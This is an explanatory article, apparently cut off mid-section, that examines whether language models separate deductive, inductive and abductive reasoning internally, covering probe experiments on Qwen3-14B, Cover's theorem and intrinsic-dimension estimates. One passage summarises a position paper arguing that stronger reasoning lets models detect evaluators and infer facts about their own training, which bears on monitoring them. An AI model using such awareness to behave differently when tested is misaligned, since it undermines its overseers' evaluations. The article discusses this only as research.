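# Whether deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning are linearly separable inside language models

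## What would it mean for a language model to represent three kinds of reasoning separately?

Logic textbooks commonly sort inferences into three types. Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. Induction generalises from examples, and abduction infers an explanation for something observed. Large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can answer questions of all three types, often well. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, have asked whether a model keeps the three types apart internally. If it does, its internal activity should lie in a different region for each type, and a simple classifier should be able to identify the type of reasoning from that activity.

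Two studies from 2026 reach conflicting conclusions about whether language models represent deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning distinctly. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, separated the three types without error in one model but concluded that their classifier was detecting the format of the test questions. Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extracted one "reasoning vector" per type, found the vectors nearly at right angles to one another, and concluded that models do represent the types distinctly. The disagreement is partly about the experiments and partly about what "distinctly" means.

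### Three inferences from one bag of beans

The threefold division goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, logicians before about 1865 commonly recognised two classes of argument, the necessary and the probable. Peirce split the probable class in two by rearranging the parts of a single syllogism. His 1878 example uses three statements about a bag of beans: a rule (all the beans from this bag are white), a case (these beans are from this bag) and a result (these beans are white). Any two can serve as premises for the third.

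| Type | What the reasoner knows | What the reasoner infers |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and case: the bag holds only white beans, and this handful came out of it | Result: the handful is white |
| Induction | Case and result: this handful came out of the bag, and it is white | Rule: the bag holds only white beans |
| Abduction | Rule and result: the bag holds only white beans, and the handful on the table is white | Case: the handful came out of that bag |

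The premises guarantee the conclusion only in the deduction. The induction is wrong if the bag also holds a black bean, and the abduction could be wrong if a second bag in the room also holds white beans.

*From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) restates the three types of reasoning for language models. Under its definitions, a chain of reasoning is deductive if each new step follows logically from the question and the earlier steps. Inductive reasoning looks for the simplest hypothesis h, as measured by a complexity function C(h), that fits every observed example. Abductive reasoning starts from an observation O and background knowledge B. Among the hypotheses H that, together with B, entail O, it looks for the one with the highest probability p(H | O, B).

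### Where the boundaries blur

The last two definitions, of induction and abduction, are very close. Wu and colleagues note that if complexity is the negative logarithm of a hypothesis's prior probability, the simplest hypothesis is also the most probable one. In the abductive formula, p(H | O, B) equals p(O | H, B) × p(H | B) / p(O | B) by Bayes' rule. The first factor is 1, because H and B together entail O, and the denominator is the same for every hypothesis, so ranking hypotheses by this formula is the same as ranking them by their prior probability, p(H | B). Both definitions therefore describe a search for the hypothesis with the highest prior probability among those that fit the data. They differ only in the kind of hypothesis sought, since induction looks for a general rule and abduction may look for a particular fact, such as where some beans came from. A model could use one procedure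 for both without making a logical mistake.

Philosophers have long argued over the boundary between induction and abduction. In an example from Igor Douven's *Abduction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011), someone who has seen many grey elephants, and none of any other colour, concludes that all elephants are grey. The inference is inductive if it rests only on the count, and abductive if it rests on the idea that the count is best explained by all elephants being grey. The evidence and the conclusion are the same in both cases, so the wording of a question about elephants does not determine which type of reasoning leads to the answer.

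Gilbert Harman argued in 1965 that induction is a special case of abduction, while other authors define induction so broadly that it includes abduction. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues review both positions in *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026) and point out that induction and abduction have the same formal profile, since the conclusions of both go beyond their premises and new information can overturn them. Peirce insisted on the "absolute disparateness" of the three types of reasoning, but in a 1903 lecture manuscript (*MS 475-476*) he admitted that an earlier paper of his had confused abduction with a particular variety of induction.

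The boundary between deduction and induction is also unclear. Suppose two-thirds of the beans in a bag are white and someone draws one at random. Peirce counted the conclusion that this bean is probably white as a deduction, since it goes from a rule to an instance. Douven's standard example of induction has almost the same form: 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, Louise is a Flemish college student, so Louise speaks both.

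The meaning of "abduction" has also changed. Douven explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* that Peirce used the word for the stage of inquiry at which people come up with hypotheses. Modern philosophers mostly use it for the stage at which people judge which hypothesis is best. Tests of language models have the same ambiguity. Salimi and colleagues found that in some "abductive" tasks a model chooses between given explanations, while in others it writes one from scratch. Findings on how well models perform abduction also conflict. One survey rates it the easiest of the three types for language models, while another assessment finds that models often struggle with it despite being strong at deduction.

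Real problems mix the types. In his later work Peirce treated them as successive phases of scientific method: abduction proposes a hypothesis, deduction works out what else must be true if it holds, and induction tests those consequences by experiment. Wang and Lei open their paper with a smaller example, in which induction from past observations supplies a premise that deduction then uses. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues took their inductive questions from a school-science test and concede that these may involve a mix of types. Their labels, like most in this field, record what the makers of a dataset meant to test, which may differ from the inference a model actually makes.

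### Hidden states and linear classifiers

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list and can mix in information from earlier tokens. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Qwen3-14B, the model that Sahoo, Jain and colleagues examined, has 40 layers, and each hidden state has 5,120 numbers.

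A list of 5,120 numbers is a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a sheet of paper. The last token of a question comes after all the others, so its hidden state can carry information about the whole question, and researchers often use that one point to represent the question. Five hundred questions then give 500 points at each layer.

Suppose each question is represented by only two numbers, x and y, so that it can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. A linear classifier computes a score for each type of reasoning and picks the type with the highest score. Each score is a weighted sum of the two numbers plus a constant. Let the deduction score be x, the induction score y, and the abduction score −x − y. A question at the point (3, 1) gets the scores 3, 1 and −4, so the classifier labels it deductive. The border between deduction and induction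 lies along the straight line x = y, where their scores are equal, and the other two borders are also straight. Training adjusts the weights and constants to put as many labelled points as possible on the correct side of the borders. The groups are linearly separable if straight borders can divide them with no errors. If one group forms a ring around another, no straight line can separate them, even if the pattern is easy to see.

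The arithmetic is the same with 5,120 numbers, and the borders are flat surfaces called hyperplanes. Researchers call this kind of classifier a linear probe when they train it on a model's hidden states without changing the model's weights.

### Three claims of rising strength

In the weakest sense, "the model represents the types separately" means that a probe can decode the type of reasoning from the hidden states. The evidence for this is accuracy well above chance on questions the probe was not trained on. Accuracy on the training questions is not evidence, because in a space of 5,120 dimensions a hyperplane can almost always split a few hundred points to match any set of labels, even random ones. Even high accuracy on new questions doesn't show what the probe has detected. If every abductive question in the collection offers two answers and every deductive question offers four, a probe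 can distinguish them by the number of answers instead of the type of reasoning.

A stronger claim is that the types occupy different regions because of the reasoning they require. The two studies of 2026 disagree about this claim. It would gain support if a probe still sorted the types correctly on questions that matched in topic, vocabulary, length and layout and differed only in the inference they required. Such questions could be modeled on the beans example, in which one set of three sentences yields all three types depending on which sentence is missing. Perfect accuracy would not support the claim if all the deductive questions came from one dataset and all the inductive ones from another, because the datasets differ in many ways besides the reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers often conclude from a high probe score that the model has learned a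 distinct representation, without first ruling out such differences.

The strongest claim is that the model runs a different computation for each type of reasoning. Differences in hidden states aren't enough to show this, because the same procedure can produce different hidden states when it works on different material. A pocket calculator holds different digits when it adds 2 and 3 than when it adds 70 and 80, but it is adding both times. An intervention could provide good evidence of separate computations, for example if disabling one component of the model ruined its deductions but left its inductions and abductions intact, and disabling another component did the reverse. Cleanly separated clusters of hidden states would not be good evidence, even with perfectly matched questions. A model might encode that a question asks for an explanation, much as it encodes that a question is in French,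 and then process it in the same way as any other question.

A model could also run three different computations without a linear probe separating them. The probe tests only for flat boundaries, at whichever layers and tokens the researcher picked. A failed probe is therefore weaker evidence against separate computations than it may seem.

### Monitoring, steering and transfer

If abductive reasoning left its own mark in the hidden states, a developer could watch for that mark, or push the hidden states towards or away from it while the model writes. *The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason to want this control. It is a position paper with no experiments, and it shares its lead author with the study of Qwen3-14B. Sahoo and colleagues argue that better logical reasoning leads towards situational awareness, meaning a system's grasp that it is an AI and of how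 people are training, testing or using it. They describe a separate pathway for each type of reasoning. Deduction lets a model draw conclusions from premises about itself, induction lets it notice patterns that distinguish evaluators from ordinary users, and abduction lets it form hypotheses about its own training. They do not claim that current models are dangerously aware.

Their model of how the risk grows multiplies separate terms for improvement in the three types of reasoning, (1 + δ_D)(1 + δ_I)(1 + δ_A) − 1, so the same total improvement raises the risk more when it is spread evenly across all three than when it is confined to one. The formula assumes that the improvements can vary independently. If a single mechanism produces all three types of reasoning, they cannot, and a monitor for one type would have no separate signal to track.

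Such a monitor would also need correct labels, and *The Reasoning Trap* shows how easy it is to mislabel an argument. It gives this as an example of deduction: systems trained on human feedback show strong preference alignment; I show it; so I was probably trained that way. The paper classifies this as modus ponens, a deductive rule. But the argument is abductive because it infers a case from a rule and a result, as in the example of the white beans on the table.

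The other practical reason is that, if the types share machinery, training a model on one should help it with the others. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, tested this by training two models of about eight billion parameters on worked solutions to problems of a single type. They tried 16 combinations of model, teacher and training method. Deductive training improved induction in nine of them and abduction in nine. Abductive training improved deduction in only four and induction in five. The order was the same on everyday-language tasks, but the best averages for the three kinds of training differed by at most two points for one model and one point for the other.

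Uneven transfer fits neither three fully separate mechanisms nor one fully shared mechanism. But it may reflect the particular tasks rather than the types of reasoning, because the experiment used only one kind of puzzle for each type. Deduction meant finding truth values that satisfy a formula, induction meant continuing a number sequence, and abduction meant working backwards from a goal. The training data also varied in quality. One of the two teacher models solved only 16 per cent of the abductive test problems, against 33 per cent of the deductive and 55 per cent of the inductive ones, and Cao and colleagues did not remove its wrong solutions from the training data. Poor training data could explain some of the weak results for abduction.

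Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, had tighter control over the data because they trained a small model from scratch on artificial stories about people, objects and family ties. They then improved it by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Across 900 combinations of training recipe and difficulty level, gains in deduction tended to rise and fall with gains in abduction, and gains in induction with gains in analogy, which they treat as a fourth family. Every recipe contained all four kinds of problem, so these correlations do not show that practice on one type helped another. Zhu and colleagues attribute the first pairing partly to a deductive step in each abductive problem, since the model has to predict what state an event would lead to in order to recover a missing event. But shared subject matter would also produce both pairings,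 because the deductive and abductive questions were about the events in a story, while the inductive and analogy questions were about who is related to whom.

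## What did a direct test on Qwen3-14B find?

Sahoo and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, 250 deductive, 250 inductive and 250 abductive questions. They trained linear probes to predict each question's type from the model's hidden states. At layer 32 of 40, the probe classified every question correctly, including those held out of its training. What this perfect score can show depends on the questions, the probe and the labels.

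### The questions and the prompt

The questions came from three existing benchmarks. The deductive questions came from LogiQA 2.0, where each question is a short passage followed by a logic problem. The inductive questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The abductive questions came from αNLI, which Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) built from very short stories and described in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*. Each αNLI question gives the start and end of a story and two versions of what happened in between. In one, Carl goes to a store, desperate for flour tortillas, and leaves frustrated. The model has to choose whether the cashier was rude or the store had only corn tortillas.

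| Source | Label | Answer options | Correct answers | Score adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deductive | 4 | 73.2% | 0.64 |
| ARC-Challenge | Inductive | 4 | 93.6% | 0.91 |
| αNLI | Abductive | 2 | 91.2% | 0.82 |

The last column is scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. The model's raw accuracy is about the same on the science questions and the stories, but random guessing would get half of the stories right and only a quarter of the science questions. The model answered 645 of the 750 questions correctly. The study used only those 645 to measure the shape of the three groups, which leaves 183 deductive points, 234 inductive and 228 abductive.

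All the questions used the same prompt template. It starts with a statement that the model is solving a logical reasoning problem and an instruction to think step by step. The context, the question and the lettered options follow, and the prompt ends with "Your reasoning and answer:". The prompts still differed in two ways: αNLI prompts list two options where the others list four, and ARC prompts leave out the context when it would only repeat the question.

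Qwen3-14B can write a long private chain of reasoning before it answers. Sahoo and colleagues switched off this "thinking" mode because they expected the style of the written reasoning to differ between the three types, which would give a probe another difference to detect. The visible answer could still contain some reasoning.

The probe uses none of that text. The researchers recorded the hidden state of the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the probe tests how the model has processed the question by that point. The experiment would miss any difference between the three types of reasoning that appears only once the model starts to write its answer.

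### How the probe learns

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for networks that classify images. They compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, which take readings without affecting it. The probe in the Qwen3-14B study has the same form. For a hidden state h it computes three scores at once:

s = Wh + b

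W is a table of weights with three rows, one per reasoning type, and 5,120 columns, one per number in the hidden state. Together with the three constants in b, that makes 15,363 adjustable numbers.

Training the probe requires a measure of how wrong it is. Logistic regression, the method used here, first turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three. For the earlier question with scores of 3 for deduction, 1 for induction and −4 for abduction, the three powers are about 20.09, 2.72 and 0.02, so the probabilities are 88 per cent, 12 per cent and less than 0.1 per cent. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. It is 0.13 if the question is labelled deductive and 2.13 if it is labelled inductive. Training searches for the weights that minimise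 the total loss over all the training questions. Alain and Bengio note that this problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

There is a complication when the groups are linearly separable. Suppose the probe already classifies every training question correctly. Doubling all the weights and constants leaves every answer unchanged but makes the probe more confident. In the example the scores become 6, 2 and −8, the probability of deduction rises to 98 per cent and the loss falls from 0.13 to 0.02. Doubling again reduces it further, so the weights would grow without limit. L2 regularisation prevents this by adding a charge for large weights. In the usual convention, training minimises

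C × (total loss) + ½ × (sum of the squared weights)

and a smaller C means a stricter limit on the weights. Sahoo and colleagues set C to 1.0, a common default.

### Why success on the training questions proves nothing

In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many ways there are to label a set of points black or white so that a flat boundary can separate the two colours. Three points on a sheet of paper that don't lie on one line can be labelled in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. In all eight, a straight line can put the black points on one side and the white points on the other.

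The four corners of a square can be labelled black or white in 16 ways, and a line can separate the two colours in 14 of them. It fails in the two labellings where diagonally opposite corners share a colour. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines Cover's way of counting, which adds one point at a time. The count starts with the eight labellings of three corners, then adds the fourth. In six of the eight cases, the dividing line can pass through the new corner while the other three stay on their correct sides. Shifting the line slightly to either side can then make the new corner black or white, so each of these six cases yields two separable labellings. In the other two cases, only one colour for the new corner keeps the labelling separable. The total is 6 × 2 + 2 = 14.

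Repeating this step gives a general formula. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states Cover's theorem for boundaries that pass through the origin. A probe's constant lets its boundary lie anywhere, which has the same effect as one extra dimension. For N points in n dimensions, the number of separable two-way labellings is then

2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose n)]

where "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. Four points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, as before. Ten points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 9 + 36) = 92 out of 1,024 labellings, so a line would separate a random labelling of ten points only about 9 per cent of the time.

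When N is at most n + 1, the formula gives 2 to the power N, so every possible two-way labelling is linearly separable. Qwen3-14B's hidden states have 5,120 dimensions, so this holds for up to 5,121 points, and the study had 750. With 10,242 points, a random two-way labelling would still have an even chance of being separable.

The same conclusion holds with three labels. The score for each type is calculated from 5,120 weights and a constant. With only 750 questions, these 5,121 numbers can be set to give each question any chosen score. Some probe would therefore reproduce the labels perfectly even if "deductive", "inductive" and "abductive" were assigned to the questions at random.

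The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, which roughly means that they don't line up more than they have to. In a plane, for example, no three points may share a line. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable when points do line up. Hidden states may come close to lining up, and separating random labels could then take very large weights, which L2 regularisation discourages. A regularised probe might therefore make some mistakes on random labels, but it could still do far better than chance on its own training questions. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe's measurements become meaningless if the probe has so many features that it can fit random labels.

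### Testing on questions held back from training

The remedy is to test the probe on questions it did not train on. Sahoo and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the 750 questions into five parts of 150, with 50 questions of each type in every part. A probe trains on four parts and classifies the fifth, and this repeats until each part has been the test set once. If the labels were assigned at random, the probes would classify about a third of the test questions correctly, however well they had fitted the training questions.

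At layer 32 they made no errors in 750 trials, so the true error rate is probably below about 0.4 per cent. Sahoo and colleagues chose layer 32 because it had the highest accuracy, and picking the best of many layers usually inflates the result. Here the effect is negligible, because luck alone would almost never produce a perfect score on 750 questions with three possible labels.

A permutation test confirms this. Sahoo and colleagues shuffled the labels among the questions 5,000 times and counted how often the shuffled labels scored as well as the real ones. They report p < 0.0002. The smallest p-value that 5,000 shuffles can normally give is 1 in 5,001, just under 0.0002, so apparently no shuffled version scored as well as the real labels.

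The test rules out only luck. Shuffling breaks the link between a question's hidden state and its reasoning type, but also the link with the source, the number of options, the topic and everything else that correlates with the label. A probe that recognised only the style of school science tests would pass just as easily.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a different safeguard. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in a vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, then trained probes to predict it. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. A good probe should do much better on the real task than on this control, and they call the gap "selectivity". In their tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than more flexible probes of similar accuracy, which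 supports using a linear probe on Qwen3-14B. But selectivity guards against memorising, and the danger in this study is that the probe learned a real feature of the questions that is unrelated to reasoning.

### Why the early layers score at chance

Sahoo and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of 41 sets of hidden states, one from before the first layer and one from after each of the 40 layers. Accuracy starts near chance (one in three) and climbs steadily to 100 per cent at layer 32. At least the start of this curve has a simpler explanation than the model gradually working out what kind of reasoning a question needs.

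Every prompt ends in the same words, so the last token is the same in all 750 prompts. Before the first layer, a token's hidden state in Qwen3-14B depends only on which token it is. The 750 points are therefore identical, and so not in general position. No probe can separate them, whatever the labels, because it must give them all the same score.

Information about the question reaches the last token through attention. In each layer, attention gives each earlier token a weight, mixes information from those tokens according to the weights, and adds the result to the last token's hidden state. The 750 points start to move apart after the first layer. They spread further as later layers add more information from the question and as the earlier tokens' hidden states come to reflect the text around them.

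The curve therefore shows when a linear probe can distinguish the three groups using the information at one particular token. That information may be available much earlier at other tokens in the prompt. For example, a probe on the token for the letter C in the list of options could rule out αNLI at once, because αNLI questions have no option C. Regularisation may also lower the early scores, because separating points that have moved apart only slightly takes large weights, which L2 regularisation penalises.

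Alain and Bengio found similar curves in image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, the probes' error rate fell from 94 per cent after the first block of layers to 31 per cent after the last. The later layers rearrange information about the photograph so that a linear classifier can read it. Alain and Bengio pointed out that these layers cannot add information, because each computes its output only from the output of earlier layers. In Qwen3-14B, later layers can both rearrange the information held at a token and add information from other tokens. We should therefore expect a rising curve for many properties of a prompt, including trivial ones.

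They also attached probes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. Its layers were still random, but passing the images through them reduced the probes' error rate from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. An untrained copy of Qwen3-14B would therefore be a useful comparison. If a probe could also sort the three groups from that copy's hidden states, the sorting could not depend on anything the model had learned about reasoning.

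### Do the labels describe the reasoning?

Sahoo and colleagues labelled whole benchmarks, not individual questions, and for two of the three benchmarks the label is doubtful.

The case for αNLI is the strongest. Bhagavatula and colleagues designed it to test abduction, and *Towards LogiGLUE* (Luo, Kumbhar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of logical reasoning datasets, also classes it as abductive. But a model can sometimes pick the right explanation without using all the evidence. BERT, an early language model, chose correctly 68.9 per cent of the time when given the whole story and 66.6 per cent when given only the ending and the two explanations. With the explanations alone it scored 59.5 per cent, where guessing would give about 50.

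Luo and colleagues label both LogiQA and LogiQA 2.0 "mixed" rather than deductive. *LogicBench* (2024), another benchmark paper, similarly describes the original LogiQA's questions as coming from standardised examinations that require diverse forms of reasoning.

The label for ARC-Challenge is the weakest. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, collected 7,787 questions from school science tests for children of about 8 to 13. The Challenge Set contains the 2,590 questions that two simple programs both got wrong. One program searched for matching sentences, and the other measured which words tend to occur together. This filter selects for difficulty, not induction. Clark and colleagues also sorted a sample of 100 questions by the kind of reasoning they involve, and none of their nine categories is "inductive".

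Their examples include different kinds of inference. One asks which element makes up most of the air, which requires recall. Another asks which genotypes can result from crossing two pea plants with known genes, and the answer follows deductively from the rules of inheritance. A third describes a place where older rock lies on top of younger rock and asks for the best explanation, which is abduction by the same definition that makes αNLI abductive.

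Sahoo and colleagues describe ARC-Challenge as requiring generalisation from observed patterns. Scientific knowledge rests on such generalisations, but someone answering a test question usually knows the general rule already and only needs to apply it. Luo and colleagues' example of induction has the same weakness. In it, Timothy has a son, James, who has a brother, John, and the question is how Timothy and John are related. They call this inductive because people learn from many cases that brothers have the same father, but someone who already knows that rule can answer by deduction.

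Labelling the questions one by one would not be easy either. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) had ten annotators label 192 Challenge questions for *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, with at least three annotators per question. Their nine reasoning categories also leave out induction. The annotators agreed unanimously on the main kind of reasoning for only 27 questions, though a majority agreed for 138. They agreed unanimously on the main kind of knowledge required for 64 questions, and the most common label there was "basic facts". The paper also reports a Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of −0.683 for the reasoning labels. That figure looks like a mistake, because the measure cannot go below −0.5 with three or more annotators per question. The counts are a better guide, and they show substantial disagreement.

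Sahoo and colleagues argue convincingly that imperfect labels make the perfect score more suspicious. If 75 of the 250 ARC questions really require deduction, a probe that detected the true type of reasoning would classify those 75 as deductive. They are all labelled inductive, so they would count as errors, and the probe's accuracy could not exceed 90 per cent. To score 100 per cent, a probe has to call every ARC question inductive, including the ones about pea plants and layers of rock. It could do this by recognising which questions come from ARC.

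But the bad labels also make the experiment weaker evidence against separate representations. Another direction in Qwen3-14B's hidden states might distinguish the pea-plant question, which calls for deduction, from the rock question, which calls for an explanation. Training a probe to put both questions in the same class would not lead it to that direction.

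## What do intrinsic dimension and convex hull overlap measure?

Besides training the probe, Sahoo and colleagues used four geometric measures to describe the layer 32 hidden states of the three groups of correctly answered questions. Intrinsic dimension and local curvature describe each group's shape, while the separation ratio and "hull contamination" compare the positions of two groups. All four results seemed consistent with the probe's perfect accuracy, since the groups differed in shape and hardly overlapped. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the whole pattern to the format of the questions. But even if the formats had matched, some of these measurements would be weak evidence that the model reasons in separate ways.

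### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Intrinsic dimension is an estimate of how many independent directions a set of hidden states varies in. Each hidden state is made of 5,120 numbers, but the states may vary in far fewer directions. Similarly, a sheet of paper is two-dimensional even when rolled up, because an ant walking on it can move in only two independent directions.

Sahoo and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, TwoNN needs only the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to its second-nearest. Suppose the points lie in a plane, and a circle centred on one of them passes through its second-nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour is the only other point inside the circle, and if the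 points are equally dense throughout, it is equally likely to be anywhere inside. For r₂ to be more than twice r₁, the nearest neighbour must fall within a smaller circle of half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the chance is one in four.

In three dimensions the same argument gives one in eight. In d dimensions, for any number x greater than 1,

chance that r₂/r₁ exceeds x = 1/x^d

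In 20 dimensions, the chance that a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as its nearest is below one in a million. The method's main advantage is that its formula does not depend on the density of the points. Facco and colleagues derive the same formula by comparing the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours.

Taking logarithms turns this law into an estimator. The chance that log(r₂/r₁) exceeds t is e^(−dt), an exponential distribution whose average is 1/d. The estimate is therefore the reciprocal of the average log ratio:

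estimated dimension = 1 / (average of log(r₂/r₁))

| Type | Correct answers | Reported dimension | Implied average log ratio | Approximate standard error of the dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | 183 | 20.6 | 0.049 | 1.5 |
| Inductive | 234 | 28.5 | 0.035 | 1.9 |
| Abductive | 228 | 33.6 | 0.030 | 2.2 |

An average log ratio of 0.049 means that the second neighbour is typically about 5 per cent farther away than the first. The figure is about 3 per cent for the abductive questions. The gap between 20.6 and 33.6 dimensions comes from this small difference in distances.

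A few unusual points can therefore change the result. Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to the distribution of ratios instead of averaging the logarithms, and they leave out the largest 10 per cent of ratios. On a 20-dimensional test set with many extreme points, their estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest ones. The formula in the Qwen3-14B study keeps every ratio. In a group of 183 points with an estimated dimension of 28.5, changing four typical ratios to 2 would lower the estimate to about 20. Near-duplicate questions could have this effect, because each would have one very close neighbour and no others nearby.

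The standard errors in the table come from a formula in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021). For n points of dimension d, the variance of a nearly identical estimator is d²/(n − 2), so the standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √n. The gap of 7.9 between deduction and induction is about 3.3 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The gap of 5.1 between induction and abduction is only about 1.8 standard errors, so those two groups may have the same dimension. The true errors may be somewhat larger, because the formula treats the ratios as independent even though two points can be each other's nearest neighbour.

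### Bias from small samples and noise

Bias is a bigger problem here, and standard errors do not include it. TwoNN assumes the density of points is constant out to each point's second-nearest neighbour. In many dimensions that neighbour is far away unless the sample is enormous, and the density can change a lot over that distance.

Capelli (2026) measured the effect in *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates*, using simulations of a small molecule. The distances between its ten heavy atoms have 24 independent directions of variation, so the correct estimate would be 24. TwoNN gave 7.6 with 100 configurations of the molecule, 13.1 with 10,000, and 15.6 with 200,000. The estimate improves slowly because the typical distance to a neighbour shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of points and d is the intrinsic dimension. In 24 dimensions,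 halving that distance takes about 17 million times as many points.

Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, also found the same downward bias in artificial data of known dimension. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes it to the edges of the data and recommends reading TwoNN values as lower bounds. Other methods also have this difficulty when estimating high dimensions from few points, and *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) rates TwoNN a top performer among those that treat small neighbourhoods as flat.

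Noise can also make the estimate too high. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a one-dimensional spiral in three-dimensional space. After they added a little random noise in all three dimensions, TwoNN gave an estimate of 2.99. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) ran a calibration test with 500 noisy points on spheres of one to eight dimensions, placed in a 32-dimensional space. TwoNN's estimates were roughly 2 to 18 times too high, so the paper draws no conclusions from its own measurements of dimension. The values for Qwen3-14B could therefore be too low or too high, and "20.6" should not be read as a count of anything in the model.

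Comparing the three types might still be useful if the bias were the same for all of them. Capelli warns that two estimates are comparable only at the same number of points, and the deductive group has both the fewest points and the lowest estimate. But the difference in the number of points is too small to explain the gap between the estimates. On one of the curves Capelli fitted to the molecular data, going from 183 points to 228 raises the estimate only from about 8.5 to 8.8. Unequal noise or uneven density would be harder to rule out as explanations.

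### What a difference in dimension could mean

A difference in intrinsic dimension between the three groups would not show that they occupy different regions. TwoNN uses only distances between points in the same group, and those stay the same if the whole group moves. Hadfield lists invariance to rotation and shifting among the properties that any sensible measure of dimension should have. Groups of different dimension can overlap, as a line through a ball does, and groups of the same dimension can be far apart.

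A difference in dimension might still reflect a difference in processing, but *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that TwoNN measures the dimension of hidden states at all. Schulte and Rügamer start from the fact that most network layers are Lipschitz, meaning that a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor. Such a layer can flatten a sheet into a line but not the reverse, so true dimension should never rise from one layer to the next. Yet estimates commonly rise in the early layers.

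This argument does not apply directly to the last token of a prompt, because attention brings in information from other tokens at every layer. The last token's hidden states can therefore gain new directions of variation. In Qwen3-14B they must gain some, because they start out identical for all 750 prompts. But Schulte and Rügamer also argue that because a language model has a finite vocabulary, its possible prompts of finite length can be listed, and so can the hidden states they produce. Such a set of points has dimension zero under the strict mathematical definition, however many points it contains.

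To find out what the estimates do track, they then ran 10,000 passages from Wikipedia through three language models and recorded the last token's hidden state at each layer. The estimated dimension rose and fell across the layers in much the same way as an entropy measure, which is higher when the points' variance is spread more evenly over different directions. This is a correlation in three models, but it suggests a more modest reading of the Qwen3-14B results, which is that the abductive questions vary in more ways than the deductive ones.

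The subject matter could easily produce that pattern. The αNLI stories can be about almost anything that happens to people, whereas the LogiQA questions come from examinations and may resemble one another more. Including only correct answers could add to the effect, because it removed 27 per cent of the deductive questions but only 9 per cent of the abductive ones, and the removed questions may have been the more unusual. If this explanation is right, a set of stories all about one topic, such as shopping, should have a lower estimated dimension than a mixed set of the same size, even though both call for abduction.

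### Why separate hulls are guaranteed

The convex hull of some points on a sheet of paper is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In any number of dimensions, it is the set of all weighted averages of the points, where the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1.

Two finite groups of points are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not intersect. If a hyperplane separates the groups, every weighted average of a group's points stays on that group's side, so the hulls do not intersect. Conversely, if the hulls do not intersect, there is a closest pair of points, p in one hull and q in the other. Consider the hyperplane halfway between them, perpendicular to the line from p to q. If p's hull reached this hyperplane at some point z, the line segment from p to z would also lie in the hull. Points on that segment just after p would be closer to q than p is, which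 contradicts the choice of p. The same argument applies to q's hull, so the hyperplane separates the groups.

Checking whether the convex hulls overlap is the same as checking whether a linear classifier can fit the training points perfectly. By Cover's theorem, such a classifier almost always exists for only 645 points in 5,120 dimensions, so the hulls would be separate however the points were labelled.

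Exact hulls would also be useless for classifying new questions. The deductive hull has 183 points, so it spans at most 182 dimensions. A new deductive question would almost certainly fall outside it, as would every inductive and abductive question.

### What "hull contamination" measures instead

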